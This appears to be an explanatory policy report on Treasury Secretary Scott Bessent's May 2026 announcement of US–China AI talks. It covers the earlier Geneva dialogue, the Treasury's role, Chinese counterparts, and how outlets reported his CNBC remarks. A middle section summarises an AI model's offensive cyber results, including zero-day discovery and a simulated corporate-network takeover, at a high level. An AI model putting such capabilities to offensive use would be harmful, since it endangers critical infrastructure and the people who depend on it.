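# Scott Bessent's Case for US–China AI Talks at the May 2026 Beijing Summit

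## US–China AI talks and AI models before May 2026

On 14 May 2026, during Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". The two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep powerful AI models away from "nonstate actors", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). The remark drew attention because Washington and Beijing had held no formal talks on AI risk for two years, and Trump's officials had shown little interest in resuming them until that spring.

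A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Scott Singer, 2026), published on the eve of the summit, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as examples. Companies usually keep such models on their own servers and sell access, so they can turn a customer away or cut one off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download and run the model, and nobody can recall it once copies have spread. A well-known example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

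A non-state actor is a person or group not acting for a government. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's former national security adviser, gave the example of terrorist organisations that use AI to paralyse critical infrastructure. Officials use "guardrails" more loosely, for almost any limit or safeguard on how companies build, release or use AI. A typical guardrail would be a test for dangerous abilities before release, which Singer compared to crash-testing a car before sale.

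### The official talks of 2023 and 2024

At a summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) covers the agreement in one sentence, in which the leaders affirm the need to address the risks of advanced AI "through U.S.-China government talks". Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported it in two sentences in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023).

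The Americans had pushed for talks. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China on the National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first responded coldly to the idea. It was unhappy about US export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and related technology to China. He said Chinese leaders changed their minds once they saw that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that they had little to lose by talking.

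Only one meeting followed, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, exactly two years before Bessent's interview. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a hotel. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired the meeting for China.

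The Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese delegation protested against US restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should lead on global rules, according to the foreign ministry's summary, translated by the technology-policy newsletter Geopolitechs. The day ended without decisions or a joint statement. *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), published by China-US Focus, suggests that this surprised nobody at the time.

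American participants blamed the two sides' different aims. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as an academic matter and quickly turned to export controls. Singer's account is similar: the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, and the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He believed that Xi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi accepted the need for some cooperation but felt much less urgency than the White House did. These accounts all come from the American side. If Beijing regarded the chip rules as the most pressing AI issue between the two countries,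 then raising them in Geneva was relevant to the talks.

Rush Doshi, who also worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, told the Wall Street Journal that Beijing limited what the talks could accomplish by sending its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency, according to a summary in The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. The official record doesn't fit this complaint well, since it shows China sending more technical agencies than the United States did. Both governments' lists of Chinese participants include the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services in China. The American officials came from the White House, the State Department and the Department of Commerce.

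A weaker version of the complaint holds up better. The foreign ministry did have the chair, and some Americans grumbled in private that the delegation leaned heavily towards diplomats and general policy officials, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. A technical ministry can send a generalist, and the official summaries name only the chairs, so the lists cannot settle the matter. (The Decoder also has Doshi leading the negotiations and dates the first round to 2023. The White House named Chhabra and Center as leaders, and 2023 was only the year of the agreement to talk.)

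The most concrete result of the Biden years came on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru, six months after Geneva. The two presidents affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The readout covers only the decision to use the weapons, although the Los Angeles Times described an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. It does not address AI in, for example, the early-warning systems that would inform such a decision, and it offers no way of checking compliance. On military AI more broadly, the leaders only called for prudence.

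Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement together before, but that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to a machine, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He worried about the longer-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything in either field. He later wrote that even this sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials distrust American risk-reduction proposals, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China had to depart from Russia's position to accept it. When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry the commitment forward, Sullivan answered, "No, obviously not."

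He says he urged the incoming administration to continue the dialogue but found it uninterested. Gewirtz remembers Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocking AI safety, which ruled out talks on the subject from the American side. For most of the following year, the two governments argued about chips instead. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* noted that there had been no formal talks for two years by the time of the summit.

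Academics and think tanks kept meeting unofficially. Geopolitechs, whose writer took part in some of these sessions, described much the same mismatch as in Geneva. The Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and the loss of control over future systems, while the Chinese participants wanted to discuss chip restrictions, content rules and copyright.

### From Mythos to the Beijing summit

Most accounts credit a single AI model with changing the American position. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose frontier model with an exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. They included flaws in every major operating system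 and web browser, and the model found nearly all of them without human steering.

One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

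The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up over earlier frontier models, with the clearest gains in attacks that take many steps. Mythos solved 73 per cent of expert-level "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated takeover of a corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result is good evidence of a threat to weakly defended networks but does not show how the model would fare against a well-guarded bank.

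Governments and banks still had reason to worry. The software behind payments, hospitals and power grids has always had bugs, but it was partly protected because few people had the skill to find them. A model that finds bugs easily gives that ability to anyone who obtains it. Bugs also take longer to fix than to find. According to Geopolitechs, most of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched or undisclosed in early May while developers worked on them. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, Reuters, 2026) reported that officials feared criminal or terrorist groups could use the model to disrupt markets and the global financial system. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency wrote to every operator of critical infrastructure in the country, asking boards to reassess their defences. In Washington, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell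 called in bank chiefs, which *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) dates to the day of Anthropic's announcement.

Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos. They included eleven outside partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool, and it committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work. It also wanted better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs of models this capable before any wide release. It refused access to a Chinese think tank, according to New York Times reporting that Semafor cited.

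This arrangement worked only as long as Anthropic kept the weights private and no rival caught up. A rival that did could publish its model for anyone to download, and Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon. By October 2026 the company was offering a successor, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified for its verification programme.

On 24 April, seventeen days after the Mythos announcement, a US Treasury official told the media that AI would be on the agenda in Beijing, including coordination on threats from non-state actors. The Wall Street Journal reported on 6 May that the two governments were considering official talks, according to Reuters. When a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about it the next day, the ministry had no information to give.

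Unnamed US officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted the discussions, and Gewirtz drew the same link on the American side. The timing is consistent with this, but it is less clear how much Beijing shared the alarm. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told ChinaTalk that some of his contacts described Chinese officials as shaken, while others said those officials saw Mythos as another familiar cyber problem. Sheehan himself thought the Americans were the ones pushing the topic, though he said this view was not based on inside information.

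Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, with the summit held on 14 and 15 May. No sitting US president had visited since his 2017 trip. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Seoul on 13 May for preliminary trade talks before travelling to China, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was a late addition to the American delegation. Much of the discussion was about trade, including a Boeing deal that Bessent had signalled beforehand, according to MEAWW's *US, China near major trade breakthrough as Bessent signals Boeing deal* (2026). Xi told Trump that Taiwan was the most important issue between the two countries and warned him against mishandling it. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Bloomberg TV that chip export controls were "not a major topic of ...", according to Fudan University.

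## Why the Treasury secretary led the American side, and who sat opposite

The Wall Street Journal reported on 6 May 2026 that Bessent was leading the American side of the proposed AI talks and that Washington was waiting for Beijing to designate a counterpart, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*. The two presidents would decide whether AI went on the summit's formal agenda. Reuters said in a story carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard that it could not immediately verify the report.

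The proposed agenda covered unexpected behaviour by AI models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. The Decoder also reported that the two countries were planning regular meetings and that a hotline was under discussion. Digital Watch attributes the hotline idea to analysts, so it may not have come from either government. Finance ministries don't usually handle any of this, least of all autonomous weapons.

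The Journal also mentioned Liao Min, one of China's vice finance ministers. According to Digital Watch, he had "been involved in discussions on setting up such a channel", but Beijing had yet to choose someone to lead its delegation opposite Bessent. Liu Pengyu, the Chinese embassy's spokesman in Washington, said only that China was ready to communicate about reducing AI risks.

### How the job came to the Treasury

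Bessent did not explain in the May interview why a finance official should lead talks on AI. The best-documented reason is that the AI talks grew out of the trade talks, which Trump had already authorized him to run, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out. Bessent held regular trade talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng through the economic and trade consultation mechanism, which was the busiest channel between the two governments' economic officials.

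Bessent and He met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur before meeting in Paris in March 2026, according to Fortune's *Bessent leads U.S. talks with China ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). They held a video call in April and met in South Korea on 13 May, which *China, US confirm Seoul trade talks days before Trump-Xi summit in Beijing* (Patrick and Magnier, 2026) described as the final round before the summit. Bessent told CNBC that the South Korea meeting was "either our eighth or ninth meeting", according to the transcript on StationLM. That roughly matches the total of eight from the seven in-person meetings and the video call.

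The officials who had handled earlier AI talks were no longer available. Neither the 2024 Geneva channel nor the State Department post behind it continued after the change of administration, according to Asia Society. David Sacks stepped down as Trump's chief adviser on AI in March 2026, less than two weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos. His departure probably made more room for Bessent, though no official has given it as a reason.

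Bessent also had a domestic role in the response to Mythos. After he and Powell called in the bank chiefs in April, the Treasury worked with the 11 largest banks to patch vulnerabilities. By mid-May it was extending the work to the "super-regional" banks, the next tier down. The banks were compiling data for the Treasury, which planned to pass it on to small and community banks. That order makes sense if the largest banks have the most security staff and the smallest can reuse what they learn. Bessent told CNBC that the process was "working very smoothly", but did not say how many flaws had been found or fixed.

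Bessent's interest in AI came partly from fears for the payment system, according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*. He later called himself "one of the point people on our AI policy", and Semafor credits him with helping move the administration away from a hands-off approach. In mid-April he and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The Pentagon was then in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its software for "all lawful uses". The Treasury could deal with Anthropic, the company behind Mythos, when the Pentagon hardly could. This may have strengthened Bessent's claim to handle AI policy, though that is also an inference.

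Bessent also chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign investments for national security risks, but this is a weaker reason for him to lead the talks. The work gives Treasury officials practice judging which Chinese interests in American technology are too sensitive to allow. But Bessent brought up CFIUS in the May interview when discussing a proposed board of investment, which would agree in advance on areas where Chinese companies could safely invest. He did not connect the committee with AI. CFIUS also has little to do with who downloads a model or buys access to one, because it reviews investments.

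Not everyone in the administration accepted Bessent's role. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports his complaint that a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly on Mythos. By June, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), his clash with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had deepened, and Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved. Asia Society describes a "major power play" by Cairncross's office to lead on frontier models, and considers the office a poor fit for that role because its natural focus is defending networks. Bessent's lead in the diplomacy seems to have rested on his trade mandate and his closeness to Trump, since no agency had a settled claim to frontier AI.

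### Liao Min and the preparations in South Korea

Liao spent most of his career in banking. From 1986 to 1993 he studied at Peking University, where he wrote folk songs and released albums, according to the South China Morning Post's *From folk singer to international finance expert*. He worked at China's central bank until 2000, then at China Everbright Group and the Bank of China until 2003, when he joined the national banking regulator. He became head of its Shanghai office in 2011. The San Francisco Fed's conference biography, *Liao Min*, gives these dates and also lists an MBA from the University of Cambridge.

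In December 2016 he moved to Beijing to work under Liu He, Xi's top economic adviser. By May 2018 he was a deputy director in the office of the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body that sets economic policy under Xi's chairmanship. He travelled to Washington that month with the Chinese trade delegation, according to Caixin Global's *Veteran Regulator Made Deputy to Xi’s Adviser Liu He* (2018). He became vice finance minister the same year. In September 2019 he led a Chinese negotiating team for the first time, in talks to prepare for a higher-level round in October, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese vice-minister heads to Washington as trade talks’ focus broadens*.

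Liao kept this role through changes of leadership on both sides. Under Biden, he was Beijing's point person for the China–US Economic Working Group, which the two governments set up in 2023. That November, he briefed the press in San Francisco after He Lifeng met Janet Yellen, Bessent's predecessor. Pekingnology translated the transcript in *China's media briefing after He Lifeng-Janet Yellen meetings*. When He and Bessent agreed in Geneva in May 2025 to cut tariffs, Liao sat beside He at the press conference. Liao also oversees the office that drafts China's tariff rules and plans its tariff negotiations, according to Fortune's *China surrounded Xi’s aide with seasoned experts to seal U.S. deal* (2025).

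Liao has written on financial technology, but his published biographies list no post in AI policy. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* notes that the finance ministry, where Liao works, has little direct involvement in AI policy either. Sheehan thought the state planning commission was more likely to lead a Chinese delegation or, failing that, the foreign ministry's arms-control department. But he thought the finance ministry might keep a coordinating role, because Liao was involved early and because the ministry is the Treasury's natural counterpart. The simplest explanation for Liao's involvement is that he was already working with Bessent's team when the subject came up.

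Bessent and He Lifeng held the last preparatory meeting before the summit on 13 May, talking for about three hours in a VIP reception hall at Incheon airport, outside Seoul. Liao and Li Chenggang, China's lead trade negotiator, accompanied He Lifeng, according to *US Treasury’s Bessent, China’s He wrap up S. Korea talks* (Kim and Goh, 2026). Kim Tae-hwang, a professor of international trade at Myongji University in Seoul, thought the two sides were "sounding each other out, rather than seeking breakthroughs".

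The public accounts of the meeting are about trade. China's state news agency described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" on economic and trade issues and practical cooperation, according to RTHK's *China, US hold 'candid' economic and trade talks* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that he had worked with He on the economic agenda for the summit, including Chinese purchases, a board of trade and the board of investment. He didn't mention AI in that part of the interview. Bessent and Liao were both in the building and could easily have discussed the AI dialogue, but nothing on the public record shows that they did.

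Beijing was slow to choose a formal counterpart for Bessent. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, reported a rumour that it was considering Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. In September, He Lifeng sat opposite Bessent.

### The case for and against a finance channel

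A finance channel can reach the people who make decisions. Asia Society's analysis centers on an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the officials who know how to test frontier models mostly lack power and the powerful officials lack that knowledge. Bessent and He Lifeng are clearly among the powerful officials. The Treasury is close to the president. He Lifeng sits on the Politburo and has known Xi since the 1980s, when both were officials in Xiamen. He also has a network inside the state planning commission, which is gaining influence over Chinese AI policy. The officials who led the 2024 talks in Geneva were far more junior.

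Bessent and He Lifeng also met often, so they could return to unresolved questions. The single Geneva meeting had no such follow-up.

The drawback of having the Treasury lead is its limited AI expertise. Asia Society called it "not traditionally a major player" on AI, and Bessent's small staff would have to coordinate many agencies that wanted to take part. The government's largest group of frontier-model testers works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. CAISI could hardly have led the talks, because it has no regulatory power and little political protection. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic.

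Bessent could borrow these people, and several analysts urged something similar. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts from the main agencies. Singer wanted the government to work closely with the companies that build frontier models, partly to keep American officials from accidentally giving away secrets. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA Group, said that sending someone of Cai Qi's rank "only helps if both sides bring real cyber, AI, intelligence, and lab-level expertise".

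The experience of 2024 supports the advice, although analysts disagree about what went wrong. MacCarthy and Schonander share Singer's view that only the Chinese delegation lacked technical experts, while Asia Society blames generalists on both sides. On either account, both delegations would need technical staff. China's finance ministry is no more technical than the foreign ministry, whose role Doshi had criticised, so Beijing would have to bring in other agencies too.

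The other worry is that trade negotiators will treat AI safety as something to trade. Beijing still wanted looser chip controls, and the economic talks were the obvious place to ask for them. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, thinks China sees American interest in AI talks as a chance to extract concessions that would help it catch up. He would pair narrow safety talks with tighter export controls, according to the news site Domino Theory. Singer, too, would reject any "chips for safety" deal.

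Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, by contrast, would consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. He calls them "an act of aggression" and notes that they did not stop China from building powerful AI. A channel run by trade negotiators is an advantage for anyone who wants such a bargain. Triolo warns that publicly attributing Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying will make technical talks harder.

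Whether bargaining would help depends on what the talks are for. MacCarthy and Schonander want the two sides to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, with neither making its precautions conditional on the other's. They point to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which each government affirmed a restraint it already favoured for its own reasons. This approach works well for better tests or software patches, which are useful to a country whatever its rival does, but less well for measures that put a country at a competitive disadvantage, such as limits on releasing open-weight models. China relies heavily on such releases and would probably want something in return for limiting them. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave pressure of that sort out of the talks.

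Bessent had limited authority to make offers. When CNBC asked him about reports that Washington had cleared Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, he said this was news to him and "a Commerce Department function". He could not settle the chip question alone, although Trump could overrule any department.

Bessent and He were responsible for both AI and trade, so a dispute over soybeans or rare earths could hold up work on AI. After the summit, Bessent listed the planned AI talks among its three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Axios reported in *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) that Bessent used a July video call with He to press China to honour its commitments on rare earths and American farm products. Their September meeting covered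 both AI and tariff cuts, according to Lawder and Slodkowski (2026) in *Bessent proposes US-China AI safety notifications in talks with Chinese vice premier*.

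## What Bessent told CNBC on 14 May 2026

Joe Kernen, a host of CNBC's morning programme *Squawk Box*, recorded the interview at about 2:15 a.m. US Eastern time (2:15 p.m. in Beijing), 45 minutes later than planned. Trump and Xi had already held their first meeting of the summit, since Bessent referred to something Trump had told Xi "today". The programme aired the interview later that morning.

Most of the interview was about trade, investment, Iran and the price of oil. Kernen asked early on about Nvidia's chips, but he came to AI in general only near the end. He mentioned a newspaper article about Anthropic overtaking OpenAI in several areas, said that hackers could use Mythos, and asked how the country should navigate all this. The programme cut away to show Trump speaking at the state banquet before Bessent answered. Kernen had asked about American companies and not about talks with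 China, but Bessent announced the AI dialogue in his reply. The best record of the wording is the "unofficial transcript" that CNBC (2026) published the same day.

### The AI passage

Bessent began with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which he called the three leading companies. He said their models were becoming more powerful very quickly and that Mythos had been a "step function jump", a sudden rise to a new level. He expected another jump with OpenAI's next release and a third from Google's Gemini within a few months.

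In his next answer he predicted what sounds like the opposite, "much more on a ramp than a step function". The two forecasts are compatible if the second was about the models' effect on businesses, which he mentioned in the same sentence. He did not spell this out, but the models' abilities could jump while their effects arrived gradually, particularly if companies patched their software in time.

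He then called the United States "the undisputed leader in the world" and said the Chinese were "substantially behind us" but had "a very advanced A.I. industry". Both claims about China mattered to his case, because there would be little point in agreeing on precautions with a country that had no powerful models, and his later argument about why the talks were possible depended on China being behind.

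Bessent announced the talks in two sentences, saying that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking and would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". The only models he had mentioned in that answer were American ones, Mythos and the expected releases from OpenAI and Google. He said nothing about open-weight models, so it is unclear whether "these models" included them.

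Bessent immediately added that all three companies had been "very good partners" to the US government, "because what we don't want to do is stifle innovation". He said the government's job was to find the "highest performance calculus", with the most innovation and the highest level of safety. This isn't a standard term, and he didn't explain how to calculate it. He also didn't say which aim should take priority when the two conflict, for example when a safety test would delay a release. He said he was "very satisfied" that the administration was well on its way to the right balance.

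In context, Bessent's remark about innovation concerned Washington's dealings with American companies, but news reports made it look more like a condition on the protocol with China. AFP's *Bessent to CNBC*, for instance, reported the planned protocol and then said Bessent insisted, "however", that Washington did not want to stifle innovation. He may well have wanted the same limit to apply to the protocol, but he did not say that it would spare companies any particular burden, or that he had discussed the point with the Chinese.

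"Everything has been voluntary", Bessent said of the companies' cooperation, and the government was "just consulting with them". That description was out of date within a month. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the government sent the company an export-control order three days later restricting foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. The government had lifted the controls on Fable by mid-July, but it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States. These later events don't make Bessent's statement wrong when he made it, but the voluntary arrangement he praised was a poor guide to how the administration would act when a release worried it.

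Kernen then asked whether the government would settle its disputes with Anthropic. Bessent would not speak for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, and suggested treating its dispute with the company as a separate matter. He said Anthropic had been "very engaged" with the White House and the Treasury over Mythos and its other new releases.

After describing the Treasury's work with banks, Bessent returned to China without being asked. He said it was "of the utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead. The two countries could have "fulsome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead", he said, and he did not think they would be having them if China were as far ahead. He added that the United States would put its best practices and values "on this, and then roll those out to the world".

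### What he left out

Bessent announced future talks and a future protocol, but he gave no date for a first meeting and did not say what practices the protocol would contain. He named no Chinese official responsible for AI. He did not say how either government would check that the other was following the protocol, or what would happen if it wasn't, and Kernen did not ask about any of these details.

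The word "protocol" is ambiguous. In diplomacy it can mean a binding agreement, while in a hospital or a laboratory it means a set procedure. Bessent spoke of a protocol "in terms of, how do we go forward with best practices", which sounds closer to a procedure than to a binding agreement.

Bessent may have been leaving the details for Trump to announce. When Kernen asked about Taiwan, Bessent said he was "not going to get out ahead of the president". A simpler explanation is that there were few details to give, because Beijing had not yet chosen anyone to lead its side. Bessent later said talks could begin within "four to eight weeks", but China did not officially confirm that timetable, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

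American senators had only an outline to react to, so they disagreed about whether to talk to China at all. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat who once worked at the State Department, told Semafor that he was not opposed but would need more detail. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the administration and hoped for parameters amounting to "some kind of international agreement", which was more than Bessent had promised. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought a channel would probably lead to theft of intellectual property.

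### Where the reports diverged

News organisations disagreed about whether the discussions had begun. In the transcript, Bessent uses the future tense throughout, saying the two sides are "going to be discussing" guardrails, "going to start talking" and "going to set up" a protocol. Semafor likewise reported that the United States planned to begin talks. Lawder reported for Reuters that the two delegations were already discussing guardrails at the summit, and AFP also wrote that the countries "were discussing" them.

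The agencies' version is defensible, because Bessent was speaking on the first afternoon of a two-day summit and "going to be discussing" could have meant the next morning. But "start talking" and "set up a protocol" fit a longer process better, and he never said the delegations had begun work on a protocol.

The following day, *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, went further than either agency and reported that the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails. MLex presented this as its own reporting, so the claim may rest on sources other than the interview. Nothing Bessent told Kernen supports it, since he spoke for the American side about what would happen and did not mention any Chinese commitment. The headline might also have led readers to think that the safeguards themselves were settled, but the article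 said only that the countries had agreed to establish them.

The two accounts also differ on the reason for the talks. According to Lawder, Bessent said that the American lead was why Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails. In CNBC's transcript, Bessent says that the lead is the reason "we are able to have" the discussions, without saying whose behaviour it explains. He could have meant that China wants to talk because it is behind, or that the United States is willing to talk because it is ahead and has less to fear. His next sentence, that there would be no such discussions if China led, fits both readings. The two claims call for different evidence, and Lawder's paraphrase includes only the first.

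AFP made the link between China's position and the talks look tighter in another way, by using "because" to join Bessent's statement about discussing guardrails to his statement that China was behind. In CNBC's version, there is a full stop between them, followed by a false start: "It will, because the Chinese are substantially behind us". Bessent may have been about to give a reason and then changed course. He made the argument plainly a few minutes later, so AFP did not distort his general view, but the later passage is the better one to quote.

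Other changes were small. AFP reported that he was "very satisfied" with how the companies had released their models, but he was talking about the balance between innovation and safety. Lawder quoted him as confident of a "smooth transition" to the new technology. In the transcript, he is confident of "a very good transition", just after saying that the work with banks was going "very smoothly".

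MacCarthy and Schonander, writing two months later, quoted Bessent as calling the talks "wholesome discussions", which changed the tone of the whole remark. CNBC's transcript has "fulsome". The two words sound alike, and "fulsome" is an odd enough choice that a listener might well correct it. Careful writers use "fulsome" to mean excessive or insincere, usually of praise, but many Americans use it to mean full or thorough, which is almost certainly what Bessent meant.

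Bessent used "fulsome" again that September, which supports the transcript. On his way into talks with He Lifeng in New York, he told reporters he looked forward to "focused, fulsome and constructive talks", as Al Jazeera reported in *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). "Fulsome" is therefore the better reading, and it means his claim was about how much the two sides could discuss rather than their good intentions, which "wholesome" would have suggested.

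### A joint protocol or American rules

Bessent's last remark, about American practices and values, is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. Earlier in the passage, "we" meant both countries, which would set up a protocol together. By the end, "we" meant the Americans, who would supply the content and take it to everybody else. Under a joint protocol, China would presumably have some say in what counted as best practice, but if the practices were to be American from the start, it is hard to see what China would do beyond accepting them.

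It is unclear what Bessent meant by "this" when he said he would put American practices and values "on this". The nearest thing it could refer to is the discussions with China. Lawder took him to mean the AI models, which would make the remark a prediction that American models would be exported around the world and carry American standards with them. AFP took him to mean that Washington would use its practices and values to decide the way forward on AI generally. On Lawder's or AFP's reading, the remark conflicts less with a joint protocol, because the United States could set rules for its own companies while agreeing on something narrower with Beijing. Bessent was also speaking to an American business audience just after stressing the need to stay ahead, and he may have wanted to reassure it that talking to China did not mean giving way.

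The two ideas are also compatible if the American and Chinese governments agree a protocol first and a worldwide roll-out follows. The day before the interview, Singer argued that some precautions, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to be worldwide, but that the United States and China must first "build the foundation for everyone else". Some influential people in Beijing held a similar view. In an essay published the same day, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy think tank, argued that only these two countries had the capacity, resources and convening power to move the world towards an effective system of AI governance, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

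That plan does not provide a reason for the foundation to be American. On the day of the interview, Cai Cuihong, who works on AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She did favour mutual exchange on reporting safety incidents, evaluating models and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She also wanted the countries of the Global South to have a place in setting global rules, which would rule out a finished package from Washington even if Beijing had approved it. Cai does not speak for the Chinese government, but her objection is an obvious one for its negotiators to raise, and Bessent's phrasing made it easier for them to do so.

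China would also have something to contribute to such talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described China's AI regulations, introduced over the previous four years, as the most extensive and detailed in the world, with mandatory registration and testing of models. It thought the United States might be ahead in developing tests and safeguards for advanced AI, but called that lead "far from guaranteed" and said future breakthroughs could come from either country. If so, a protocol made up only of American practices would be worse than one that drew on both countries' work, whether or not China would sign it.

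"Values" are a bigger obstacle than "best practices". A good test of whether a model can break into a bank's network works equally well in the United States and China, and a government can adopt it without conceding anything about its political system. Bessent did not say which American values he had in mind or how a protocol about non-state actors would express them. Singer's proposal avoids values by confining the talks to extreme risks and how to test for them.

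In a later speech in New York on 10 November, shortly before another meeting between Trump and Xi, Bessent presented the dialogue as a way for the two countries to share methods of testing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is much closer to the mutual exchange Cai had asked for than to the roll-out Bessent described in May.

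## The claim that China talks because the United States leads

Bessent claims that the United States is ahead of China in AI, that this lead is the reason the two countries are talking, and that they would not be talking in the same way if China were ahead. A reader could accept that the United States is ahead and still doubt that this explains the talks.

### Whose willingness the lead explains

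In May it was hard to tell whether the US lead was meant to explain Beijing's willingness to talk or Washington's. Bessent clarified this on 23 June at the Economic Club of New York, where he said the Chinese were willing to have a discussion "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

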